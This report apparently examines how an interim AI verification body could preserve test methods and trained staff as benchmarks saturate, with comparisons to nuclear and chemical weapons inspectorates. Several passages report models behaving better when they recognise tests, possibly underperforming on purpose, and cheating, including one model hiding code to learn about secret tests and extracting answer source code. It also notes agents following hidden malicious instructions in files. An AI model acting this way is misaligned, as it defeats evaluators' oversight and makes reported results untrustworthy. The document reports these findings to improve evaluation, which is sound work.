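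By the same formula, a suite meant to last two years, starting from a horizon of 27 hours, would need much longer tasks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the tasks would have to be about 100 times that long, or roughly 2,700 hours each, which is more than a year of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, about 290 hours would be enough.

The cost of a task rises in proportion to its length, but doubling the length of the tasks keeps the suite useful for only one more doubling time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Doing the same with 2,700-hour tasks would take 270,000 hours. Evaluators can estimate how long tasks take people instead of timing them, as METR did for 26 of its 31 longest tasks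 in version 1.1, but this makes the scale less certain.

Cotra also points out that a project taking one person many months often consists of shorter pieces that a team could do in parallel. A model that can do the pieces may be able to do most of the project. In that case, a very long task is not much harder than a fairly long one, and adding it to the suite keeps the suite useful for only slightly longer.

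Several studies bear on how far to trust the formula:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error affects all tasks equally, L and h move together and the forecast stays the same.
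- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found with 228 tasks and 26 models that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Outside that range it rises fairly steadily with each multiple of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The formula is unsafe for suites of very short tasks, but this objection has little force at current horizons.
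- Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

An interim body should therefore estimate d separately for each subject it tests. A 3.6-month figure from software tasks is weak evidence of how long a biology test will last.

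### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on very large collections of text, much of it from the internet. Published benchmark questions and answers may end up in that text, and a model can then reproduce an answer without being able to work it out. The resulting score overstates what the model can do. Akhtar and colleagues cite an extreme case from earlier work, in which a model trained directly on test questions achieved nearly perfect accuracy.

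Close variants of the questions can have a similar effect to exact copies. Developers who repeatedly tune their models against a familiar format will also raise scores on that format, even if no item has leaked.

Akhtar and colleagues compared 52 public benchmarks with eight whose test data were private, and found no meaningful difference in saturation. With only eight private benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is plausible, because secrecy prevents models from memorising the answers but does not stop them from getting better at the underlying skill. A verification body has good reason to keep its test items private, since scores on them are easier to trust, but it should not expect a private test to separate the best models for longer.

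### Weak elicitation and small budgets

An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) may succeed only if it has time to try several approaches and correct its mistakes. Testers who stop it early record a failure on a task that the agent might complete for a user who could pay to run it longer.

MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July 2026 briefing from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute warned that anyone reading an estimate of a new model's cyber risk should consider the computing budget behind it, and that the most informative evaluations may be expensive. Cheap tests could distort decisions on whether to release a model. Their results also go out of date sooner. If computing becomes cheaper, an attacker may be able to afford a budget that the testers once thought unrealistic,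 and a finding that the model could not do something will no longer hold.

The software around a model also affects its results, though METR found the effect fairly small. When METR moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to the UK institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's estimated time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them. In a second comparison, on the new suite, the results for three models were almost identical. All the differences were smaller than one doubling of the horizon, so two competent set-ups may disagree by less than a few months of progress. Both set-ups were serious attempts at elicitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a careless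 attempt would miss.

### Models that recognise a test

Some evaluations measure tendencies, such as whether a model deceives its users or gets around restrictions when it has the chance. These evaluations are informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. According to METR's progress report for December 2025 to February 2026, AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and can and do choose to behave better in tests.

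A model's awareness that it is being tested most directly affects tests of its tendencies. A model cannot show a skill it lacks, so success on a difficult task remains good evidence of ability even when the model knows it is being tested. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a capable model could hold back. METR has begun work on this problem, including automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

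When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it looked for evidence beyond the scores. *Progress Report June-August 2025* describes an AI review of the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The same review found many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of factors that could make the results misleading. It needed OpenAI's cooperation for both kinds of evidence.

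A model can recognise an artificial situation without having seen the particular questions, so new test items alone would not stop models from recognising tests. METR is considering test environments realistic enough that models would not recognise them as tests, though it is unclear whether anyone can build these. It is also exploring probes, which are used to look for signs in a model's internal activity that it is thinking about being tested, and it may look into how companies could track worrying behaviour in real use.

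### Safety tests without headroom

Developers and governments often want safety evaluations to provide evidence that a model can't do something, such as carry out a serious cyberattack or automate AI research. Failing a demanding test of the relevant skills is evidence of this if the evaluators elicited the model's abilities well. Once models pass, evaluators can no longer use the test to put an upper limit on what they can do, and need a harder test or another kind of evidence.

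The evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how little test evidence can remain. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, METR (2026) judged the model "a substantial step above" Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR relied mainly on one task, a budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic, which filled in a questionnaire and made a researcher available for interview. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain.

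METR worked under an unpaid agreement and approved the final text, which Anthropic could review and edit. For its broader view of AI research at the company, METR refers readers to a separate assessment that drew on much more internal information. As tests become too easy for the models, evaluators depend more on what a developer will tell them. A verification body in this position would rely partly on access agreements that the developer can end, and not only on methods it can rebuild itself.

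### Tests that last longer

Some tests take longer to saturate than others. In the 60-benchmark study, benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and two of the expert-written ones, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated after long use. The researchers treat this with caution because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. Expert authorship seems to delay saturation rather than prevent it. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had "remarkable staying power", according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), but was clearly saturated by May 2026.

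Epoch AI argues that the familiar evaluation design, with text-only questions that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours at most, is now obsolete. It suggests giving up at least one of these features, or setting problems that human experts can't solve. Some alternatives have no fixed maximum score. For example, a task that measures how much a model can speed up a program can still distinguish between models after they pass the best human result. Others use unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check, although a problem is no longer a fair test once its solution is public.

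Harder tests can also come from ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. High scores on checkable tasks therefore don't establish that models can do a whole job, and tests of real work still leave room for scores to rise. But people have to judge the results, which is slow and makes scores harder for a second team to reproduce.

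How much saturation matters also depends on what an agreement requires. Ranking the best models requires a test that none of them has mastered. If an agreement instead set a fixed limit, such as a ban on releasing models with a particular dangerous skill, a saturated test could still show that a newly tested model had that skill. It would be most useful for models some way behind the leaders, because whether they have the skill is still in doubt. It could not show how far a model exceeded the limit, and a failing score would be evidence of compliance only if the testers had tried hard enough to draw out the skill and the model had not deliberately underperformed.

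## Parts of a test method that outlast the test

When models master a test, the evaluators still have most of what they built around its questions, though some parts go out of date sooner than others. They have rules for scoring answers, measurements of how long people took, a procedure for getting the best performance from a model, the software that ran the test, a method for calculating uncertainty, and transcripts of what the models did. They may also have a scale that connects the old scores to those on the next test.

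| Layer | What ends its usefulness | Rough useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Models master them or learn them in training | Months to a few years |
| Scoring rules | Models start producing a different kind of output | A few years |
| Human baselines | The tasks drop out of use | As long as the tasks |
| Elicitation protocol | New models respond to different settings | Years for the procedure, one model for the settings |
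| Test software | Maintenance stops | Years, with upkeep |
| Statistical design | The data stop fitting its assumptions | Decades |
| Stored transcripts | Missing details make them unreadable | Indefinite, if complete |
| Linking scale | The next test shares no models or items with the last | As long as tests overlap |

The estimate for test items draws on the study of saturation in 60 benchmarks. The other estimates are rough judgements based on the short history of AI testing.

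### The Network's guidance, step by step

Several of the longer-lived layers appear in *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best Practice* is written for third-party evaluators, who test models that others have built, and assumes they will use existing tests. It covers automated evaluations, in which software scores the answers, often by using another language model as a judge.

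The steps for choosing benchmarks should last because they don't depend on a particular model or test. Evaluators start with an objective, such as comparing several models or assessing how far one model could help with cyberattacks. They then define the construct, the exact ability they want to measure, and note what it excludes. Next they select benchmarks. They read test items by hand where they can, check that the difficulty suits the models, and consider whether the answers may have leaked into training data.

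The protocol sets out how evaluators give the items to the model and score its outputs. Scoring has to be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model can fail with another.

For elicitation, the guidance divides the items into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five items, adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This stops them from tuning the prompts to the questions that produce the reported result, but scoring fewer items makes the result less precise. On a 200-item test, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. If only 50 of those items are left for the final score, the margin is about 11 points. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of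 thumb and says the number of items in each set matters more.

Evaluators then write the code, number each version, and begin with small runs to catch mistakes before the full run. They keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of the judge's decisions, along with the model version, the provider, the code version and all settings. They continue debugging throughout by reading transcripts, especially of failed runs, for cheating, refusals, misunderstood instructions and signs that the model has identified the task as a test. They also compare early results with published scores, because a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model.

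Much of this comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft from 30 January to 31 March 2026. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document follows the first two parts but doesn't cover how to interpret results. The US draft also covers agents, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered NIST its researchers' own findings on how reliable agents are.

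The Network's guidance doesn't cover agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them too. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, and human uplift studies, which measure whether a model helps people do more than they could with other tools, such as an internet search. It doesn't explain how to build a new test either. An agreement on dangerous AI would probably need most of these.

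The Network's members took 20 months from its founding to agree on guidance for the simplest kind of evaluation. The drafting was fairly quick, since the document appeared less than six months after the US draft it builds on. Agreement seems to take longer where good practice is still unsettled. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed how to test whole AI systems, rather than models alone, among the unsettled questions. The institute says agents are a priority for the Network's next guidance. An interim body that waited for agreed international methods would therefore start with methods for an older kind of AI.

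### Inspect and stored transcripts

Inspect is UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. Frameworks of this kind send questions to models, give agents their tools, handle errors and log the results, so evaluators don't have to rewrite these functions for each test. Inspect also includes many public benchmarks. Its modular design lets evaluators replace a saturated set of items and keep the rest of the test.

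METR uses Inspect, and UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia used it in a joint exercise on cybersecurity. Singapore ran its half of the same exercise on other software, Moonshot, so Inspect is not a universal standard. UK AISI presented another tool, its Engineering Playbook, at the Network's Seoul meeting in July 2026. Shared software saves work, but someone has to maintain it, as the test-ban body's ageing programs show.

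Transcripts need less upkeep, and evaluators can use them to answer questions that nobody had asked at the time of the test. In the cybersecurity exercise, evaluators wanted to know how much a bigger computing budget would help. They noted how many tokens, the small units of text that models process, each attempt in the completed runs had used. For any smaller budget, they counted an attempt as a success only if it had succeeded within that limit. This gave them results for budgets from 10,000 to 5 million tokens without running the models again, and they found that the two models gained little beyond 1 million.

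Stored results also let evaluators correct mistakes. In March 2026, METR fixed an error in the statistical model behind its time horizons, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It could recalculate the figure for every model from existing data, including models that developers had since withdrawn. Anti-doping laboratories keep samples for a similar reason.

### Human baselines and statistics

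A human baseline, such as the time an expert takes on a task, doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. Its main weakness is noise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When researchers estimate the length without timing anyone, 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of four.

Timing more people on a task gives a more accurate estimate of its length. By METR's figures, the average of four people's times would fall within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time. An interim body could make its baselines more accurate by adding to them every year, whereas test items only lose value. But the baselines are useful only while the tasks are. If experts come to do all such work with AI, the time they need without it will also be harder to measure and less relevant.

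Statistical methods last longest. NIST's AI 800-3 report describes how to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the test questions, which often gives a more precise estimate of uncertainty. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. One benchmark, GPQA, has since saturated, but the method works just as well on its replacement. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, have used similar methods for decades.

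### Linking an old test to a new one

A linking scale puts scores from different tests on one measure. It needs an overlap, either models that took both tests or items that appear in both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, uses such overlaps to combine many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models, including those that never took the same test.

A simple version assumes that a model's odds of success equal its ability divided by the difficulty of the test:

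odds = ability / difficulty

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 80% means odds of 4. Suppose that model B has taken two tests, and two other models have each taken only one of them.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | not tested | 50% |

If the difficulty of the old test is set at 1, model A's odds of 1 on it give A an ability of 1, and model B's odds of 4 give B an ability of 4. B's odds on the new test are 0.25, so the difficulty of that test is 4 / 0.25 = 16. Model C has odds of 1 on the new test, so its ability is 16. C never took the old test, but it would have odds of 16 on it, which is a score of about 94%.

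If a new test shares some items of known difficulty with an old one, testers can measure a new model's ability from its score on those items. They can then use its scores on the other items to work out how difficult those are.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies a fuller version to 40 sets of benchmark results from 2024 to 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has scores on 17 of them, which helps connect the earliest tests to the latest. The calculation also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models, and gives saturated benchmarks less weight at the top of the scale.

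Linking fails in several situations:

- The shared model is close to the ceiling. If B's old score had been 81% instead of 80%, the estimated difficulty of the new test would have risen by about 7%. A change from 98% to 99% would double it. Evaluators should therefore link the tests before the old one saturates.
- The tests measure different abilities. A single scale assumes that one ability explains all the scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks, cites earlier evidence that model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. Such a benchmark might fit neatly on a capability scale and still reveal little about safety.
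- Shared items leak. Models trained on them will find them easier, and the scale will overstate progress.

Public institutions are well placed to prevent test items from leaking. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian institute, recommends that impartial bodies, including the Network's members, keep part of each test private. They can then detect contamination by comparing scores on the private and public parts. The post warns that the private part has to be large, because developers can use published items to generate similar training data. NIST's new testing programme also uses data that models cannot see in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

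### CORE-Bench after saturation

A saturated test may still measure something other than accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. The best agents had come close to a perfect score.

They first found that the test itself had faults. Of its 45 tasks, 15 had errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 could be solved by a shortcut. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. The team corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, which left 39. The corrected version was saturated too, with one agent scoring 100% and several scoring 97.4%. Another 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original had not covered, were also saturated.

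Agents with the same accuracy differed in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 97.4% accuracy at about 60% lower cost than GPT-5.4 on a high reasoning setting. Repeated runs showed how consistent the agents were, and also that they judged their own work badly. Five agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%.

The scaffold, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, affected scores more than the choice among leading models. GPT-5.4 on a medium setting scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. The odds implied by these scores differ by a factor of almost 18, which is more than the difference in difficulty between the two tests in the example above. A shared model can therefore link two tests only if its scaffold stays the same, so an interim body would have to preserve old scaffolds as well as old scores.

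Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether agents help people reproduce results from papers. Five of the researchers worked on 20 papers in 50 sessions, 25 with an agent and 25 without. The sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of those sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. But the participants had helped write the study, and nobody had verified the correct answers in advance.

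The case is good evidence against discarding a test as soon as its scores bunch at the top. The cost of completing a task may be especially useful to a verification body, because a dangerous ability matters more when it becomes cheap to use. But measuring cost or consistency doesn't make the test able to show again what the best models cannot do.

### The same test in several countries

A method is worth more to a treaty body if different countries can use it and get the same result. The Network has published three joint testing exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined all ten members' roles in each and found that the institutes leading the exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but the published reports do not record it running a model. The exercises have therefore tested cooperation more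 than independent replication.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on nine of those languages, including Cantonese and Telugu.

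Nine members took part in the third exercise, which tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two halves. One half tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. It used 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, with two models as agents and two more as judges. Singapore ran the main tests, and the participating institutes translated tasks and graded the results.

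An agent passed if it handled a task safely. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These figures come from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little. Of the two judge models, one contradicted the human graders in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, and both were usually more lenient. The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other too, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Two countries could run identical tasks and report different pass rates because their graders judged such cases differently.

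The other half measured skill at cyberattacks. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79). The three testers agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. Each then varied different settings.

The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. In one comparison, the models solved about 8% and 11% of Cybench attempts, against 57% and 68% on Intercode. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one model, whose Intercode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. South Korea varied the temperature of another model in the fraud and leakage tests and found no significant effect. Testers therefore can't assume that settings that suit one model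 and test will suit the next, but they can reuse the routine of trying several settings on a small sample.

Faults in the test environment were a more serious obstacle. A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the agent could not download a file that opened in a web browser. In another, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A capable agent could often work around these faults, but they may have lowered the scores. Institutes that want matching results would have to share the environment as well as the questions and prompts.

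Singapore and South Korea later tried a stricter comparison, in a test of whether agents leak data during routine work. They agreed on the agent's main features and the grading criteria, then built two environments separately to see whether this changed the findings. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* explains that inconsistencies between automated and human grading in the Network's exercise partly prompted this follow-up. Building the environments separately is a better way to test whether a method still works when a different institution uses it.

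### From chat models to agents

In 2023, evaluators typically tested a chat model by asking it a question and grading its reply. Parts of this method can carry over to agents. In the third joint exercise, the fraud and leakage tests reused the broad method of the earlier exercise on chat. Evaluators again translated tasks, had native speakers check them, and compared human grades with those of a judge model. They also applied lessons from the earlier round, such as keeping the judge model's verdicts off the human graders' main worksheet.

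The evaluators had to rebuild much of the content. Public tests for agents were scarce, so they adapted some chat questions by changing requests for instructions into requests to carry out the act. They then had to supply simulated tools, such as a file reader or a search function, and translate parts of their code. Some tools broke because a name had changed in the task but not in the tool.

The old scoring rules did not suit agents well. A chat model passes if it refuses a harmful request, but an agent might begin a harmful task and then stop to ask a question. Human graders failed agents for this, while some judge models passed them. Evaluators also had to grade the whole sequence of actions, since an agent may do something unsafe on the way to a harmless result. Refusal is also a failure when the user's request is harmless and the only threat is an instruction hidden in a file.

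The Farsi results show how a pass rate carried over from chat testing could mislead in tests of agents. When a harmless user's task contained a hidden malicious instruction, both agents scored as safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which analysed these results, attributed this to weaker skill, because the agents often failed to operate the translated tools. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A protocol for agents therefore has to record whether the agent could have carried out the harmful act, which testers had less reason to record when they assessed chat replies.

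A test protocol written in 2023 would need major changes before it could be used on agents in 2026. Its objectives, record-keeping and statistics would still be sound, and so would its rule of keeping test items used for tuning separate from those used in the final test. The tasks, scoring rules and environment would be largely new, and building them is most of the work. An interim body could keep its procedures through such a change, but it would still need evaluators who could tell which of the old rules no longer applied.

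## Trained staff

A verifier's knowledge of particular tools goes out of date when the tools do. The rest of what a verifier knows is judgment about how to design a test, interpret an odd result and deal with the party under inspection. This judgment takes longer to learn and stays useful longer.

In AI testing, tool knowledge includes how to run a test in a particular software framework and which prompts suit a particular model. METR's staff had to learn a new framework when they moved from Vivaria to Inspect. Analysts who read seismic traces off paper in the 1980s also had tool knowledge that few people need now, but what they knew about telling an explosion from an earthquake is still correct.

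When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon suite, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Written rules can cover tricks that evaluators have already seen, but staff still have to recognise new ones.

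Evaluators also have to know when a test can no longer measure what they need to know. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR concluded that it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks.

Negotiating with a developer requires a different sort of judgment, because evaluators have to anticipate what the company will want to withhold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could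 and could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. Knowing how to negotiate terms like these will still be useful when the models are different.

### Tacit knowledge in weapons design

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi made the best-known argument about what specialists cannot write down. Tacit knowledge is what people can do but cannot fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle. They learn it through practice, often alongside someone who already has it.

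MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, be uninvented, contrary to the common view that textbook physics makes this impossible. Building the weapons also takes skill, and if designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to rediscover much of it.

Part of the evidence came from interviews with designers at the American weapons laboratories, who explained that their computer programs only approximated an explosion and that knowing when to trust the results took judgment that newcomers needed years to acquire. The rest was historical. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of the American bomb from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it at Los Alamos. Both countries still took longer than the United States to build their first bomb, though they should have been faster if written information were enough.

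The interviews are stronger evidence than the delays in the Soviet and British programmes. Those programmes also had to produce plutonium in war-damaged economies, which could account for much of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that inventing the bomb a second time would probably be easier than the first, if only because people would know that it could be done.

The argument about practice applies well to AI testing, where evaluators learn to tell poor elicitation from real inability by working through many runs, preferably with a more experienced colleague. The prototype data centre in Virginia offered this kind of practice before the test-ban body had its own centre.

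Other parts of the nuclear comparison apply less well to AI. When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons designers lost the experience that had trained their judgment. AI evaluators get new models to practise on every few months, provided that developers give them access. Without that access, an interim body would be in much the same position as the designers. It might keep its procedures but would gradually lose the people who knew how to apply them.

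If a testing body lost all its evaluators, the skill would also survive among AI developers, who employ their own people to test models. The body could hire some of them, which would be much quicker than working out again how to test models, but it would then depend on the companies it is meant to check.

Finally, weapons designers dealt with physics that stayed the same, but some of an AI evaluator's judgment goes out of date, especially their sense of how fast models are improving. Cotra, for example, had to raise her forecast of time horizons sharply within a few months of making it.

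### The seven-year limit in Vienna

The test-ban secretariat makes its specialists leave after a fixed time. CTBTO's *Regulations and Rules of the Preparatory Commission* (2023) allow only fixed-term appointments of up to three years each. The Executive Secretary, who heads the secretariat, may renew them, but no one has a right to renewal. The Executive Secretary must bear in mind the "non-career nature" of the Commission when granting appointments.

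The seven-year limit comes from an administrative directive of July 1999, according to Abe (阿部, 2007) in *国際機構における職員任期政策と職員の身分保障問題*, a study of tenure limits in international organisations. The article on appointments does not mention seven years. The directive provides for a first appointment of normally three years, then up to two more of two years each. The member states had agreed early on that the Commission should not offer careers, but they could not agree on a maximum term, so they adopted the staff regulations in 1998 without one. A recent CTBTO vacancy notice gives seven years as the current maximum.

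The directive covered about 190 professional staff, directors and others recruited internationally. It did not cover locally recruited General Service staff, who do administrative and technical support work. According to CTBTO, separate rules limit staff on short-term appointments to 729 days and consultants to 130 working days in total. The secretariat therefore cannot keep a departing specialist for long by rehiring them as a consultant.

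The secretariat had 325 staff at the end of 2025. In a steady state, the number of people who leave each year equals the number of staff divided by their average length of service:

departures per year = staff / average years of service

The limit does not apply to everyone. If it did, and everyone stayed for seven years, about 46 people (325 / 7) would leave each year. In the Commission's 2008 budget, which Abe cites, 187 of the 286 posts were professional, or about 65%. The same share of 325 is about 212 people.

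| Average service | Departures a year, about 212 capped staff | Departures a year, if all 325 were capped |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 30 | 46 |
| 5 years | 42 | 65 |
| 4 years | 53 | 81 |

The limit by itself therefore forces out about 30 people a year, and the total is higher because some staff leave early. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague provides a check on this method. Its own seven-year limit covered about 350 professional staff, which implies 50 departures a year, and Abe reports that it had to replace 40 to 50.

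In thirty years, the posts capped at seven years can turn over completely four times. If everyone serves the full term and arrivals are evenly spread, staff in these posts will have been there for three and a half years on average.

This matters most for work that the Commission does rarely. Its Integrated Field Exercise, a large-scale rehearsal of an on-site inspection, was last held in 2014, and CTBTO's 2025 annual report confirmed Namibia as the host of the next one, in 2026. Unless the Commission made exceptions, nobody who held a capped post during the 2014 exercise could still hold one for the next. Everyone in a capped post at the end of 2025 would also have arrived after North Korea's last nuclear test, in September 2017. They may have studied that test or taken part in smaller exercises, but they would have learned how the secretariat responded to it from records and colleagues.

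### Why states want rotation, and what it costs

States adopt tenure limits mainly to stop a secretariat from growing too large and too set in its ways. In the OPCW negotiations, member states also wanted to prevent staff from routinely extending their contracts and to have a steady supply of new people. For an AI body, rotation would also bring in evaluators who had worked with current models. Those who left could take their experience back to national institutes.

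The OPCW's Director-General argued in 1999 that a strict limit on how long staff could serve would make the organisation less effective, raise the cost of hiring and training, and cause instability if many people left at once. He proposed a maximum of nine years, with extensions where necessary. The member states chose seven, but did not decide until 2003 when the seven years would start. They then spread the departures by replacing one-seventh of the staff each year, and let the Director-General keep some people longer. They first meant this power to end in 2009 and later extended it to April 2012. The personnel department's workload doubled in 2003.

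A new body hires much of its first staff within a short period, so departures tend to bunch. In 2002, the secretariat in Vienna decided that the seven-year limit ran from the Commission's founding in 1996. An employee who had joined in March 1997 learned in 2003 that the Commission would not renew their contract when it ended in April 2004. The employee appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations. In February 2004, the tribunal upheld the limit in principle but set aside the decision not to renew, because the employee's contract did not mention the limit. An interim body that wants staff to rotate should therefore write the limit into its first contracts.

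The secretariat has ways to reduce this loss. The vacancy notice links the limit to knowledge transfer and succession planning. Locally recruited staff provide continuity in procedures, but their posts do not require a university degree, so they are unlikely to replace a departing seismologist's judgment. There is also a large community of specialists outside the secretariat, with more than 2,000 people taking part in the Commission's 2025 science conference. The secretariat had reduced its vacancy rate to 5% by the end of that year, so it can evidently fill its posts, though new recruits still have to learn the job.

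Abe points out that a limit on tenure does more damage in verification than in fields such as finance, where recruits can bring the same skills from other organisations. He suggests that specialised posts might eventually have different rules. This would suit an AI body well, as it could set shorter terms for the engineers who maintain its test software and longer ones for the people who design tests or negotiate with developers.

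The staff regulations also make expertise the main consideration in hiring, while requiring attention to recruiting from as many countries as possible. Seismologists work all over the world, but people with experience of testing the most advanced models are concentrated in a few countries, so an AI body would often have to choose between the most experienced candidate and a more even spread of nationalities.

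### Keeping inspectors ready for Iraq

United Nations inspectors had to preserve their skills while inspections in Iraq stopped for almost four years. The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its inspectors. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. A year later the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff were UN employees. UNMOVIC could not begin inspections until November 2002.

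While waiting for inspections in Iraq to resume, the UN inspection commission UNMOVIC built a roster of trained specialists. A small permanent staff in New York ran the training courses, and most of the specialists then went back to their ordinary jobs but remained available for service in Iraq. More than 200 people had completed the training by the time inspections resumed. The roster cost far less than a standing inspectorate, and its members kept using their technical skills in their laboratory and industry jobs.

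The permanent staff also worked through UNSCOM's archive of inspection reports and Iraqi documents from the 1990s. They used it to identify unanswered questions and choose sites. This gave new inspectors a detailed account of what their predecessors had seen and a basis for checking what Iraqi officials told them.

The preparations worked. The Security Council gave UNMOVIC's inspectors stronger powers on 8 November 2002, and they began inspections 19 days later. They made 731 inspections at 411 sites before withdrawing in March 2003. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and neither did the American-led searchers after the invasion. Some former UNSCOM inspectors complained that UNMOVIC had let too much experience go, but it could still mount a large operation at short notice.

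UNMOVIC went on training people after 2003 and had more than 300 on its roster. It carried out no further inspections, and the Security Council ended its mandate in June 2007. By then the staff had written a compendium of more than 1,000 pages on Iraq's weapons programmes and on how inspectors had investigated them.

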